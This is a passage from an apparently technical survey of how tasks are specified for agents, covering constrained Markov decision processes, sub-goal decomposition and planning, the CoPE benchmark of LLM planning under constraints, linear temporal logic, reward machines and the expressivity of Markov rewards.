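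Failure states and budgets sort individual histories, but when chance plays a part, an agent may not know which history its actions will produce. The usual model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. As *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets it out, this is a Markov decision process with a reward for each step, plus cost functions C₁ to Cₘ, each with a limit dᵢ. The agent looks for a policy π that solves

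maximise J(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

J(π) is the expected sum of rewards under the policy, and J_Cᵢ(π) is the expected sum of the i-th cost. In both sums, a reward or cost at step t is usually multiplied by γᵗ, with γ below 1, so that later steps count less.

The limit applies to an average over runs, which is a much weaker requirement than a failure state. Suppose a delivery car must not enter a playground, and entering costs 1. Ignoring discounting for the moment, the car has three routes:

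| Route | Reward | Chance of entering | Score with a penalty of 5 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| around the block | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| fast along the edge | 12 | 0.01 | 11.95 | 11.91 |
| straight across | 18 | 1 | 13 | 9 |

If the rule means "never", the car has to go around the block. If it means "expected cost at most 0.01", the car takes the edge, because one disastrous run in a hundred exactly meets the limit. With a penalty of 5, the car drives straight across, since this earns 8 more than going around, before the penalty. A penalty of 9 deters it from driving across but not from taking the edge, which earns 2 more than going around and has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of incurring the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed 200 to make the car go around the block.

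When cost is limited only in expectation, the agent also has a reason to use up the whole allowance. If the edge route is closed, the best policy is to drive across the playground in one run out of a hundred, chosen at random, which raises the average reward from 10 to 10.08. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 after 44 steps counts as 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, so a car that is *certain* to enter the playground for one step at that moment still meets the limit of 0.01.

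Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write such constraints. Some limit the expected number of steps in unsafe states, some limit the probability of ever entering one, and the strictest require the agent to stay within its limits with probability 1. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least as large as the probability of entering an unsafe state, so a limit on the number also limits the probability. A limit on the probability does not set the same limit on the number. If the car spends 20 steps in the playground whenever it skids off the edge, the probability is still 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on probability, though the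 two are not equivalent.

Testing alone cannot show that a policy never breaks a rule. A policy that breaks a rule in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a violation. Guaranteeing that a policy never breaks the rule requires a proof about the dynamics, and that guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world used in the proof.

### Limits that apply after every history

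Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that the usual constraint limits only the expected cost from the start. This lets low costs early in a run offset high costs later, and low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. Suppose the car skids off the edge route only on ice, one morning in a hundred is icy, and the car can detect the ice before it sets off. The best policy under the average limit of 0.01 is to take the edge on dry mornings and drive straight across the playground on icy ones. On an icy morning, it is certain before the car sets off that it will enter the playground, but the policy still meets the limit because the average over all mornings is 0.01.

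Gan and Mandal instead limit the expected *remaining* cost after every history the agent can reach, with a threshold that depends on the current state. If the threshold on an icy morning is also 0.01, the car's probability of entering the playground that morning must be at most 1%, however safe the other mornings are.

An ordinary constrained process generally has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but under Gan and Mandal's stricter rule the agent may also need to remember earlier states. In their example, a run begins in one of two states, and both lead to a third state where one action earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. The cost threshold is 0 for one starting state and 1 for the other. An agent that uses only the current state can never take the action, because it can't tell which threshold applies, whereas an agent that remembers where it started can take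 it when the threshold is 1.

Policies that remember the history are also easier to compute. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time algorithm, but the policy it finds may earn slightly less than the optimal reward and slightly violate the limits.

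### Limits and penalties

Subtracting λ times the cost from the reward turns a limit into a penalty, so any method that maximises reward can handle the constraint. This is the right choice when the assigner would accept a violation whenever the reward gained exceeds the penalty, as with a parking fee. It becomes a problem when λ is a guess at the penalty needed to produce a certain level of compliance.

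*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between the objective and the penalised quantity, not the level that quantity reaches. A designer who wants at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero can state that directly as a constraint, but has to find the matching penalty coefficient by trial and error. With a poor coefficient, even successful training solves the wrong problem. *Constrained Policy Optimization* reports a test in which a coefficient of 1 produced agents that heavily violated the constraint, while a coefficient of 5 produced agents that never learned to earn any reward. Designers have the same difficulty choosing a coefficient when they penalise side effects.

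A limit on expected cost can select an outcome that no penalty coefficient λ selects. Suppose the car has to use one route every day, and the three routes have rewards of 10, 13 and 18 and expected costs of 0, 0.5 and 1. A limit of 0.5 selects the second route. A penalty would select it only if λ were both below 6, so that it beat the first route, and above 10, so that it beat the third. Choosing between the first and third routes at random, with equal probability, would give an average reward of 14 at the same expected cost as the second, but the requirement to use one route rules this out.

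Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but adjust λ during training, raising it while the cost is over the limit and lowering it while the cost is under. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess λ. The limit is usually still on expected cost, though, so it has the weakness that Gan and Mandal describe.

### When constraints conflict

Suppose the designer of the driving task sets a speed limit to protect the passengers. A limit of 2 is compatible with the 5-second deadline, because the car can arrive in time at any final velocity above about 1.63. With a limit of 1.5, the car crosses after 5.41 seconds at the earliest, so no run satisfies both the limit and the deadline, although each is easy to satisfy alone.

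Some conflicts are visible in the definitions. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the goal is to have a blue block on a red one, but a constraint forbids stacks of more than one block, so the whole goal region lies inside the failure region. The conflict between the deadline and the speed limit appears only when someone works through the dynamics, which in a large world can be as hard as solving the task.

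When no policy can satisfy all the constraints, neither formalism helps much in deciding what the agent should do next. A constrained decision process has no allowed policy, so there is nothing to maximise. Under the pass-or-fail definition, every run fails equally, whether the car arrives a hundredth of a second late or hits a wall.

One response is to rank the constraints. The agent satisfies the most important constraint as well as it can, then uses the next one to choose among the runs that remain, and so on. If the speed limit ranks first, the car crosses at velocity 1.5 and is 0.41 seconds late. If the deadline ranks first, the car arrives just in time and exceeds the limit by about 0.13. In both cases the agent breaks only the lower-ranked constraint, and by as little as it can.

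A strict ranking goes wrong if the agent can always improve on the top constraint. If the car has to minimise the chance of an accident before it considers anything else, the deadline matters only when two plans are equally safe, and the car may never leave. The cauldron example has the same problem, with fullness in place of safety. If the top constraint is a threshold instead, such as "an accident risk below one in a million", the car can consider the lower-ranked constraints once it has met the threshold.

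Thórisson and colleagues suggest that an agent can perform as many of several tasks as possible. Applied to conflicting constraints, this means satisfying as many as possible, which works poorly if they differ in importance. The agent would hit a pedestrian if that let it meet both the deadline and the fuel budget. It could instead report the conflict and let the assigner decide which constraint to relax, but only if it notices that no solution satisfies them all.

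### How constraints affect language models

Huang and colleagues tested how well large language models plan when a task includes one extra constraint. Their benchmark, CoPE, covers four kinds of constraint. They illustrate all four with a problem in which a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to reverse the stack.

| Kind | Added sentence, in short | Steps in the example plan |
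|---|---|---|
| none | – | 4 |
| initial | all three blocks are on the table | 2 |
| goal | all three blocks should end up on the table | 2 |
| action | after moving red, move yellow immediately | 6 |
| state | no stack may ever exceed one block | no plan exists |

This use of "constraint" is broader than the task theory's. The initial and goal sentences replace part of the problem and can make it easier, while the action and state sentences limit how the model may solve it.

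The researchers wrote 100 constraints for BlocksWorld, where the model rearranges stacks of blocks, and 100 for CoinCollector, where it moves through a house to find a coin. They paired each constraint with one problem. In some tests the model wrote the plan itself. In others it translated the problem into a formal language, such as the standard planning language PDDL, and a conventional solver searched for the plan. A program then checked whether each plan worked under a correct formal description of the constrained problem.

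The study dates from October 2025, and a later revision added newer models. These are its BlocksWorld results, given as the percentage of correct plans first without constraints, then with them. In the PDDL tests shown, the model translated the problem without the constraint, then edited the translation to add it.

| Model | Model writes the plan | Model writes PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 74 |
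| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 92 → 48 | 66 → 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 75 → 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 → 27 | 41 → 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 27 → 14 |

Scores fell similarly in CoinCollector, where Gemini-3-Flash dropped from 93% to 57% when it wrote the plans itself. On BlocksWorld problems with 50 blocks, it dropped from 97% to 42%. When the researchers replaced the names of blocks and actions with nonsense words, it dropped from 88% to 25%, which suggests familiar wording had been helping it. Huang and colleagues conclude that a one-sentence constraint "consistently halves performance". This is roughly right for the stronger results, but a few scores that were already close to zero rose slightly.

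The drop does not measure how often the models broke the constraints, because a plan could also fail if the model invented an impossible move or missed the goal. A model that tries to obey a constraint and fails is also different from an agent that breaks one to get a better result. The benchmark allows some unsolvable problems, although the paper's own definition excludes constraints that leave no valid plan. If only a valid plan counts as correct, even a perfect planner scores below 100% on a set that includes unsolvable problems. The newest models in the study are nearly a year old, so current ones may do better.

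In the PDDL tests, the reference solution for "do not stack block 1 on top of block 2" adds a fact that marks this pair as forbidden and changes the stacking action so that it is available only for unmarked pairs. The rule becomes part of the solver's model, so the solver cannot produce a plan that breaks it. A robot at a real table could still put one block on the other, and if the language model mistranslates the rule, the solver's plan may break it. The language models made more syntax errors in PDDL3, a version of the language with its own syntax for constraints, and generally did worse than with ordinary PDDL.

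## Sub-goals and how a task is decomposed

A designer can list sub-goals along with a task, but more often the agent has to find its own. A household robot told only to put clean plates in the cupboard must work out that it needs a sink full of hot water. Like a goal, a sub-goal is a substate to reach, but the agent seeks it only because it helps to reach something else.

### Working backwards from the goal

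Backward chaining is the standard way to find sub-goals. The agent looks for a rule whose effect is the goal and makes the rule's precondition its new goal. It repeats this step until it reaches an action it can perform.

Belenchia describes rules that an agent can use in both directions. Each is a small causal model with a cause on the left and an effect on the right. When the agent observes the cause, it predicts the effect. When the effect is a goal, the agent makes the cause a sub-goal. Suppose the robot wants a sink full of hot water:

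1. One model has "the plug is in and the hot tap runs for three minutes" on the left and "the sink is full of hot water" on the right. The plug is already in, so the robot needs only a running tap.
2. Another model has "the gripper is on the tap and turns" as the cause of a running tap. The robot now needs its gripper on the tap.
3. A certain command to the arm's motors puts the gripper there. The robot can issue that command, so the chain ends.

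Some models include several conditions that must all hold, like the plug and the tap. Others include alternatives, such as a tap or a kettle, where one is enough. Each model also has a count of how often it has been correct, which helps the agent choose between models. If the agent observes an unwanted effect, such as water on the floor, the same backward step gives a possible cause.

Backward chaining looks only for causes of the goal. The running tap also empties the hot-water tank, but the robot discovers this only if it uses its models forwards as well, from the action to its effects.

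The search can also become very large. In *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2013) gave a planner a single rule for finding routes through three cities: to reach b, first reach some place c next to b, then go to b. In the largest test, each city had 100 locations, with direct roads between about four-fifths of the pairs. A typical location therefore had about 79 neighbours, so there were nearly half a million ways to work back three steps from the destination. Without guidance, the planner solved only the smallest problems, with 10 locations per city, and it was slow and found poor routes. With the same rule and a general-purpose estimate to choose which sub-goal to try first, it solved all the problems quickly and found nearly optimal routes.

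### Task networks, goal networks and options

Planners often start with hand-written methods for decomposing tasks. In a hierarchical task network (HTN), each method breaks a named task into smaller tasks, and the planner applies methods until only actions remain. *HTN Acting* (de Silva, 2018) defines a task network as a set of labelled tasks with a formula that constrains them. The formula can order two tasks, or require a condition to hold just before a task, just after it, or throughout the time between two tasks.

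De Silva's example is a Mars rover that has to transfer soil data to its lander. If its battery is low, the rover opens a radio connection, sends the data and closes the connection. The connection has to hold until the rover closes it. Otherwise, the rover drives to the lander, uploads the data and hands over the soil sample.

A task in such a network is only a name, with no condition for checking whether it has succeeded. The planner depends on the methods being correct, and a missing or faulty method can make it overlook valid plans. Shivashankar and colleagues recount that SHOP, an early HTN planner, was out of the 2000 International Planning Competition because its developers had made an error in describing one of the test domains.

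Shivashankar and colleagues propose hierarchical goal networks, in which methods break goals into sub-goals. To move a crate across a city by truck, the sub-goals are that the truck is at the crate, the crate is in the truck, the truck is at the destination and the crate is at the destination. Each is a condition on the state, so the planner can skip any that already hold. If no method fits, it can fall back on ordinary planning, which also works with goals. The route-finding rule needed one method in a goal network but three in SHOP2, SHOP's successor, which had separate methods for when the agent was already at the destination, one step away or further off. The comparison comes from the developers of goal networks, although one of them, Dana Nau, also worked on SHOP.

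Task networks work better than goal states for some tasks. A robot that has to walk round the block from the front door finishes where it began. If the planner's goal is "at the front door", that goal already holds and the planner does nothing. A task network can specify the walk itself.

An option is a routine, often learned by trial and error, that an agent can treat as a single action. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. They defined an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the routine may start, π is the policy it follows, and β(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. A robot's option "go to the door" might start anywhere in the room, steer towards the door and stop on arrival.

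| Form | What it contains | When a part is finished |
|---|---|---|
| task network | methods that break tasks into smaller tasks | the agent has carried out its actions |
| goal network | methods that break goals into sub-goals | the sub-goal's condition holds |
| option | a start set, a policy and a stopping rule | the stopping rule ends the routine |

An option can stop before reaching its sub-goal. If the option also stops after 30 seconds to save power, the robot may still be in the middle of the room, and a planner that treats the robot as being at the door will get the next step wrong.

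### Splitting by action, feature or function

Belenchia lists three ways to split a task: by its actions, by its variables, or by the functions that make it up. The list comes from work on teaching AI systems step by step. Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *A Task Analysis for Automating Arrival Control*, apply it to the work of air traffic controllers who maintain enough distance between landing aircraft.

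In the simplified version, the system's inputs are each aircraft's speed and distance from the runway, and it can tell an aircraft to speed up or slow down by 10%. It earns 10 points for every landing and loses 1,000 if another aircraft lands within a minute of it.

Splitting the task by action, which the paper calls decision-based, gives three decisions: predict the landing times, detect conflicts and resolve them. One decision can use others. To resolve a conflict, for example, the system has to predict landing times again and check for new conflicts.

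Splitting by feature separates the conditions under which the system works. The system might first learn to predict arrival times without wind or rain, then with wind only, then with rain only, and finally with both. Each part is the whole prediction task in a smaller range of states. Bieger and Thórisson expect this order to speed up learning, and it lets the system handle easy cases while a person deals with the rest. But wind and rain may affect an aircraft differently together, so a system that has mastered each alone still needs to train on both.

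Splitting a task by function means choosing parts that would be useful to the people doing the job. For example, a warning about conflicts could be worth adding to the controllers' software before the system can resolve them. *Task analysis for teaching cumulative learners* uses the same three-way split to design a curriculum, which differs from planning because a lesson does not have to be a step in the finished task.

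Belenchia also proposes one sub-goal for each independent mechanism that leads to the goal, so that the split does not depend on personal preference. If the agent knows the code, opening a bicycle lock with three wheels has three sub-goals, one for each digit. If a single wheel sets the first two digits together, from 00 to 99, there are only two sub-goals. The agent may turn the wheels in any order.

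This works less well if the agent does not know the code. The wheels still turn independently, but the lock opens only when all three digits are right, so the agent cannot tell when it has reached a sub-goal. It may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If each wheel clicked at the right digit, it would need to try at most 30 positions.

### When a decomposition is sound

The wheels of the lock do not interfere with one another, but most sub-goals are less well behaved. If the agent is to reach goal g by making sub-goals g₁ to gₙ all hold at the end, the decomposition has to meet four conditions:

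- **The sub-goals suffice.** Any valid state that lies in all their regions also lies in region(g).
- **They can hold together.** The agent can reach at least one state that lies in all the regions.
- **They last.** Work on one sub-goal does not undo another that the agent still needs.
- **They respect shared limits.** The whole plan stays within its budgets and out of the failure states.

Sub-goals that are only stages on the way to a goal do not have to hold at the same time. A truck delivering a crate must be at the crate's old address and later at its new one, but it cannot be at both at once. Each stage has to last until the next step has used it, and the final stage has to bring about the goal. A robot washing plates must keep the hot water in the sink until the plates are clean, and can then drain it.

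### The Sussman anomaly

A problem with three blocks, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, shows how sub-goals can meet the first two conditions and still interfere with each other. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

The two sub-goals suffice, since they *are* the goal, and they can hold together in a tower with C at the bottom and A at the top. But the agent cannot finish either one first without having to undo it:

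- If it starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. B is now underneath A, so the agent has to take A off again before it can put B on C.
- If it starts with B on C, it can do so in one move. A is now at the bottom of a stack of three, and the agent has to take B off C to reach it.

A planner that completes one sub-goal at a time and returns to any that it has undone needs five moves if it starts with "A on B" and seven if it starts with "B on C". The best plan takes three: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first and last moves serve "A on B", and the middle one serves "B on C". Neither order of the two sub-goals produces this plan, because the planner has to achieve "B on C" partway through its work on "A on B".

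A partial-order planner finds the three-move plan by keeping the moves for both sub-goals in one plan and fixing their order only where necessary. A block can't be moved while another is on top of it, so C has to move before B is put on C, and B has to move before A is put on B. A designer could get the same result by adding "C on the table" as an earlier sub-goal. The agent then reaches the three sub-goals in order, with one move each, without undoing any of them.

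Undoing a sub-goal adds only a few moves here because the agent can always put a block back. But a robot that ices a cake before baking it can't fix the cake by replanning.

In arrival control, resolving one conflict can create another. Suppose four aircraft, A to D, are due to land in 10, 11.5, 12 and 13.5 minutes. B and C are only half a minute apart. If B speeds up by 10%, it lands after 10.45 minutes, too close to A. If C slows down by 10%, it lands after 13.33 minutes, too close to D. Bieger and Thórisson's method tries speeding up B first, then slowing C, and if both changes would cause a new conflict, it slows C anyway. Delaying D to 15 minutes then resolves the conflict between C and D, provided that no aircraft is close behind D. The report therefore scores each command by how it changes the total conflict among all the aircraft, because a command can resolve the conflict it was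 meant for without reducing the total.

### Sub-tasks that share a budget

A shared budget can make a decomposition fail even if every sub-task passes its own check. Suppose the car in the driving task gets a brake, and its route becomes two stretches of 8 units with a stop between them. The designer makes each stretch a sub-task with a deadline of 3.5 seconds and an energy budget of 10. If the car burns 6 units of energy at full power and then coasts, it covers a stretch in 3.47 seconds. Each sub-task meets its deadline and budget when tested alone, but the two together need 12 units of energy, and the car has only 10 for the whole route.

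No other way of driving saves the plan. Meeting the deadline takes at least 5.86 units per stretch, or about 11.7 in total. (This assumes that the brake uses no fuel and stops the car at once.)

The designer can avoid the error by dividing the energy budget in advance. If each stretch gets 5 units, the two sub-tasks together cannot use more than 10, and a test now shows that the car takes at least 3.74 seconds and misses the deadline. But a fixed division can also reject good plans. If one stretch needed 3 units and the other 6.5, an equal split would rule out the second even though the total is only 9.5. It is more accurate to start the second sub-task with whatever energy the first has left, but then the designer cannot check the second without knowing how much that is.

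de Silva's rover has the same difficulty. Driving to the lander and processing images each use half the battery, and neither can begin unless the battery is more than half full. From a full charge, the rover can do either but not both. If it drives first, it may lose old images when new ones overwrite them. If it processes the images first, it can still send the soil data by radio but may lose the soil sample. Recharging between the two would save both. A planner that looks ahead can notice this before the rover does anything, whereas an agent that chooses each step as it goes may find out only when the battery is low.

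### Does the chance of success multiply?

Thórisson and colleagues suggest comparing the difficulty of tasks by dividing the number of action sequences that solve a task by the number of all possible sequences. This ratio is the chance that an agent acting at random succeeds. Counting every sequence is practical only for very small tasks, so they propose calculating the ratio for a large task from those of its parts, and say that joining tasks in series "multiplies the ratios".

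This is right for two separate lights that each need one particular setting of three switches. A random setting turns on the first light with probability 1/8 and both with probability 1/64. In general, though, the rule is

P(both succeed) = P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds, given that the first has)

The chances of the separate tasks multiply only if success in the first makes no difference to the chance of success in the second.

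The car's two stretches violate this condition. Suppose a random driver burns a whole number of units on each stretch, from 1 to 10 with equal probability. Starting with a full tank, a driver who burns 6, 7, 8 or 9 units meets the deadline with fuel left, so the chance of success on each stretch alone is 0.4. Multiplying gives 0.16 for both, but the true chance is zero, because a driver who succeeds on the first stretch has at most 4 units left and needs nearly 6 for the second.

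Dependence can also make success more likely. If a visitor picks one of ten keys at random, and the same key opens both the front door and the flat, the chance of getting into the flat is 1/10 rather than 1/100.

The error can become large in a long task. Suppose an agent performs each of 100 sub-tasks correctly in 99% of runs and cannot repair a mistake. How often it completes the whole task depends on how the failures are distributed across runs. If the failures are independent, it completes about 37% of runs. If they all occur in the same runs, it completes 99%. If no two occur in the same run, every run contains exactly one failure and the agent never completes the task.

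It is hard to infer from a language model's score on a long task how reliably it handles each step. In the 50-block tests by Huang and colleagues, adding a constraint cut Gemini-3-Flash's score from 97% to 42%. If every plan took 50 moves and mistakes were independent, the model's accuracy per move would have fallen only from 99.94% to 98.3%. But a model that misreads the constraint may get the whole plan wrong from the start. The scores also do not distinguish a badly chosen sub-goal from a mistake in carrying out a good one. Separating the two would require giving the model a correct list of sub-goals and measuring how much its score improves.

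### When to drop a sub-goal

Even a sound decomposition may stop making sense while the agent is working through it. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) gives the example of an agent who wants to quench her thirst and sets out to buy a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water, so she should give up on the soda and buy the water.

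Earlier BDI programming languages, which explicitly represent an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, could get this wrong. An agent written in AgentSpeak might give up on quenching its thirst altogether because one step was blocked. An agent written in CAN or its successor CANPLAN might wait in the shop indefinitely for a delivery of soda.

The usual classification has three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved the goal. A single-minded agent also drops a goal that it believes is impossible. An open-minded agent also drops a goal when the reason for having it no longer applies. Single-mindedness does not settle the soda case, because the shop may restock next week and buying soda is therefore still possible. An open-minded agent would stop looking for soda if a friend gave her a glass of water on the way to the shop.

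Sardina and Padgham designed a language, CANPLAN2, with a strategy between single-minded and open-minded. A goal in this language comes with a success condition, a program for reaching it and a failure condition. They prove that an agent drops such a goal only in one of these cases:

- It believes that the success condition holds.
- It believes that the failure condition holds.
- A higher goal that the sub-goal was meant to serve has succeeded or failed.
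- The agent can do nothing further towards the sub-goal, but has another way to pursue a higher goal.
- The sub-goal is part of a larger goal that the agent tries to solve by planning ahead, and it finds no plan.

The sold-out soda is an example of the fourth case. The agent first looks for another way to reach the sub-goal, such as a vending machine outside, and switches to water only if she finds none. If there is no water either, she keeps the sub-goal and waits, since she would gain nothing by abandoning it. This order preserves as much of the existing plan as possible.

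de Silva's rover can switch in a similar way. When it chooses to drive to the lander, it keeps the radio method in reserve. If it then processes its images and the battery runs low, it can no longer drive, but it can still send the data.

Under CANPLAN2's rule, an agent switches plans only when her current one is blocked, so she will still buy the soda if its price has tripled and the water is free. Sardina and Padgham also acknowledge that she may persist for too long if she always has something to try but nothing works, as when a shop assistant keeps sending her to another shelf. A limit on time or money would stop her, but only if someone includes it in the failure condition.

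When the designer supplies a sub-goal, the agent also has to know whether it is a requirement or only a suggestion. If "a sink full of hot water" is a suggestion, a robot that finds a dishwasher can leave the sink empty. If it is a requirement, or if the robot earns a reward for it, the robot has a reason to fill the sink even after the dishwasher has cleaned the plates.

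## Tasks about whole histories, and what a reward can express

A designer who makes a sub-goal compulsory restricts the history as well as the result. Suppose a delivery robot is told "deliver the parcel, then return to the depot, and never enter the yard before delivering". Its world has one variable, the robot's location, which can be depot, street, yard or house. The robot starts at the depot and hands over the parcel when it first reaches the house.

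No substate of this world describes success, because the robot is at the depot both before it sets off and after it finishes. A failure state can't express the rule about the yard either, because the robot is allowed to cross the yard on its way back.

A second variable for the parcel's location would solve both problems. The goal would be {robot at depot, parcel at house}, and the failure state would be {robot in yard, parcel on robot}. This works only because the parcel stays where the robot left it, so the present state records what happened earlier. If the task is to ring the doorbell and then return, the present state contains no such record.

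### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists have used since Amir Pnueli's work of 1977, describes histories directly. A formula is true or false of a whole history, starting from its first state. It combines ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) with four operators, including the □ and ◇ already used for goals to maintain or achieve a condition:

| Operator | Name | When it is true |
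|---|---|---|
| ◯p | next | p holds in the next state |
| □p | always | p holds now and in every later state |
| ◇p | eventually | p holds now or in some later state |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that |

The delivery task is

¬yard U (house ∧ ◇depot)

The part in brackets requires the robot to be at the house and, later, at the depot. The rest requires it to stay out of the yard until that visit to the house. "Until" also requires its second condition to come true, so a robot that avoids the yard forever without delivering anything does not satisfy the formula.

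Small differences in a formula can change the task. ◇house ∧ ◇depot does not express "deliver and return", because a robot that starts at the depot, delivers the parcel and stays at the house satisfies it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) discusses a subtler case, in which a cleaning robot should go to the kitchen and turn on the dishwasher in the next step. The formula ◇(kitchen ∧ ◯dishwasher) allows the robot to walk in and out of the kitchen all morning and turn on the dishwasher only on its tenth visit. If the robot has to turn it on during the first visit, the designer must write ¬kitchen U (kitchen ∧ ◯dishwasher).

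### Adding memory to the world

A small automaton can check the delivery formula as the robot moves. It has four states, and the robot's next location determines which one follows:

| Current memory | Robot at depot | In street | In yard | At house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carrying | carrying | carrying | failed | delivered |
| delivered | done | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| done | done | done | done | done |
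| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The designer can now add the automaton's state to the world as an extra variable, *memory*, with the initial value "carrying" and this table as its update rule. A robot that goes from the depot through the street to the house and back through the yard ends with *memory* at "done". A robot that goes out through the yard also ends at the depot, but with *memory* at "failed". The task is now an ordinary goal substate, {memory = done}. It needs no separate failure state, because a robot whose *memory* is at "failed" can never reach "done".

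The same construction can express the rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one next, and it lets a region of states represent some procedures after all. But it has several drawbacks.

- **Size.** Every combination of an old state and a memory value is a state of the larger world. Four locations and four memory values give at most 16 states, which is harmless. A robot that has to visit 20 rooms in any order needs a record of which rooms it has visited, and that record has 2²⁰ values, or about a million.
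- **Access.** The agent has to see the memory variable or keep track of it. At the house, the location alone does not tell the robot whether it came through the yard.
- **Errors that last.** If a sensor reports the yard by mistake while the robot is in the street, the memory changes to "failed" and nothing the robot does later can change it back.
- **Counting.** A finite memory can count up to a fixed limit but no further. "Return to the depot as many times as you visited the house" needs a counter without an upper limit, which makes the larger world infinite.

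### Failures that show and failures that never do

Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if every violation shows in some finite part of the history. For example, a controller that must never let a reactor overheat has visibly failed once the reactor overheats. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite history could still continue in a way that satisfies it, as with a goal that has no deadline, which an agent can never be said to have failed. The delivery task combines a safety property, "stay out of the yard before delivering", with a liveness property, "deliver and then return".

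A finite test can catch a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property. Adding a deadline to a liveness property lets a finite test catch a violation, but the automaton then has to count steps, so a limit of 20 steps makes its memory up to about 20 times as large.

Logicians call a task co-safe if every success can be established from a finite history, as it can for the delivery task. If a patrol has to visit the depot infinitely often, □◇depot, no finite history settles whether the robot has succeeded or failed, so no memory variable can turn the patrol into a substate to reach.

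### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches rewards to an automaton of this kind. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a rule for changing state when the agent detects certain events, and a rule for the reward in each state. In the paper's running example, the machine gives a robot a reward of 1 if it brings coffee to the office without stepping on any decorations, and 0 otherwise.

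Stepping into the office gives a reward of 1 if the robot has fetched coffee and 0 if it has not, so the reward is a function of the reward machine's state as well as the robot's location and action. Any standard learning method can therefore handle the task if the agent observes both its location and the machine's state. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses the same combined observation, but computes the events from a sequence of experiences instead of a single step.

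Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the agent the machine's rules, so it can learn more from each step. A robot that enters the office without coffee gets no reward, but it can work out what reward the same step would have brought with coffee, and so learns the way to the office for later. With simple table-based learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy. A second method, which trains a separate option for each change of the machine's state, can settle on a worse route. The option for fetching coffee learns to reach the nearest coffee station as fast as possible, even if another station would make the whole trip shorter.

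*Skill Machines* (2022) notes that safe and co-safe formulas, and formulas about finite histories, can be converted to reward machines that give a reward of 1 for an accepting transition and 0 otherwise. The paper assumes a deterministic world, so that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. When outcomes are random and rewards are discounted, these can be different policies. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot has two routes for a delivery. The safe route always succeeds and takes 10 steps, so its expected discounted reward is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The shortcut succeeds half the time and takes 2 steps, so its expected discounted reward is 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41. An agent that maximises discounted reward takes the shortcut and fails half the time.

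Discounting causes an even bigger problem for the patrol task. If each visit to the depot gives a reward of 1, a robot that visits after one step and then gets stuck for ever has a discounted return of 0.9. A robot that visits every tenth step for ever has a return of only about 0.54, although only this second robot performs the task.

### The reward hypothesis

In these examples the designer starts with a formula and derives a reward from it. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is much broader. It is the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) connects this to John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If the definition and the hypothesis are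 both correct, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examine the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. She may use only a Markov reward, which depends on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on anything earlier. Whether she can always convey her task depends on what a task is, and the paper considers three answers:

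| What Alice specifies | What the reward has to do |
|---|---|
| a set of acceptable policies | give them all the same expected return from the start, and every other policy less |
| an ordering of policies, possibly partial | give the policies expected returns in that order |
| an ordering of trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length | give the trajectories total discounted rewards in that order |

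Orderings of trajectories can express preferences that a goal state leaves out. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that idles at the start from one that walks into the fire. An ordering can also express a task with a fallback, such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a sub-goal in under twenty.

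If the task is to follow one deterministic policy that needs no memory, a reward is easy to find. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a reward of +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. But Abel and colleagues prove that, under each of their three definitions of a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

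Suppose a car alternates forever between two streets. On each street, its policy picks the left or the right side of the road. The designer accepts either side as long as the car uses the same one on both streets, so of the four deterministic policies, LL and RR are acceptable and LR and RL are not.

Let V*(s) be the highest return any policy can achieve from street s, and let Q*(s, a) be the return from choosing side a there and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose some Markov reward makes both LL and RR optimal.

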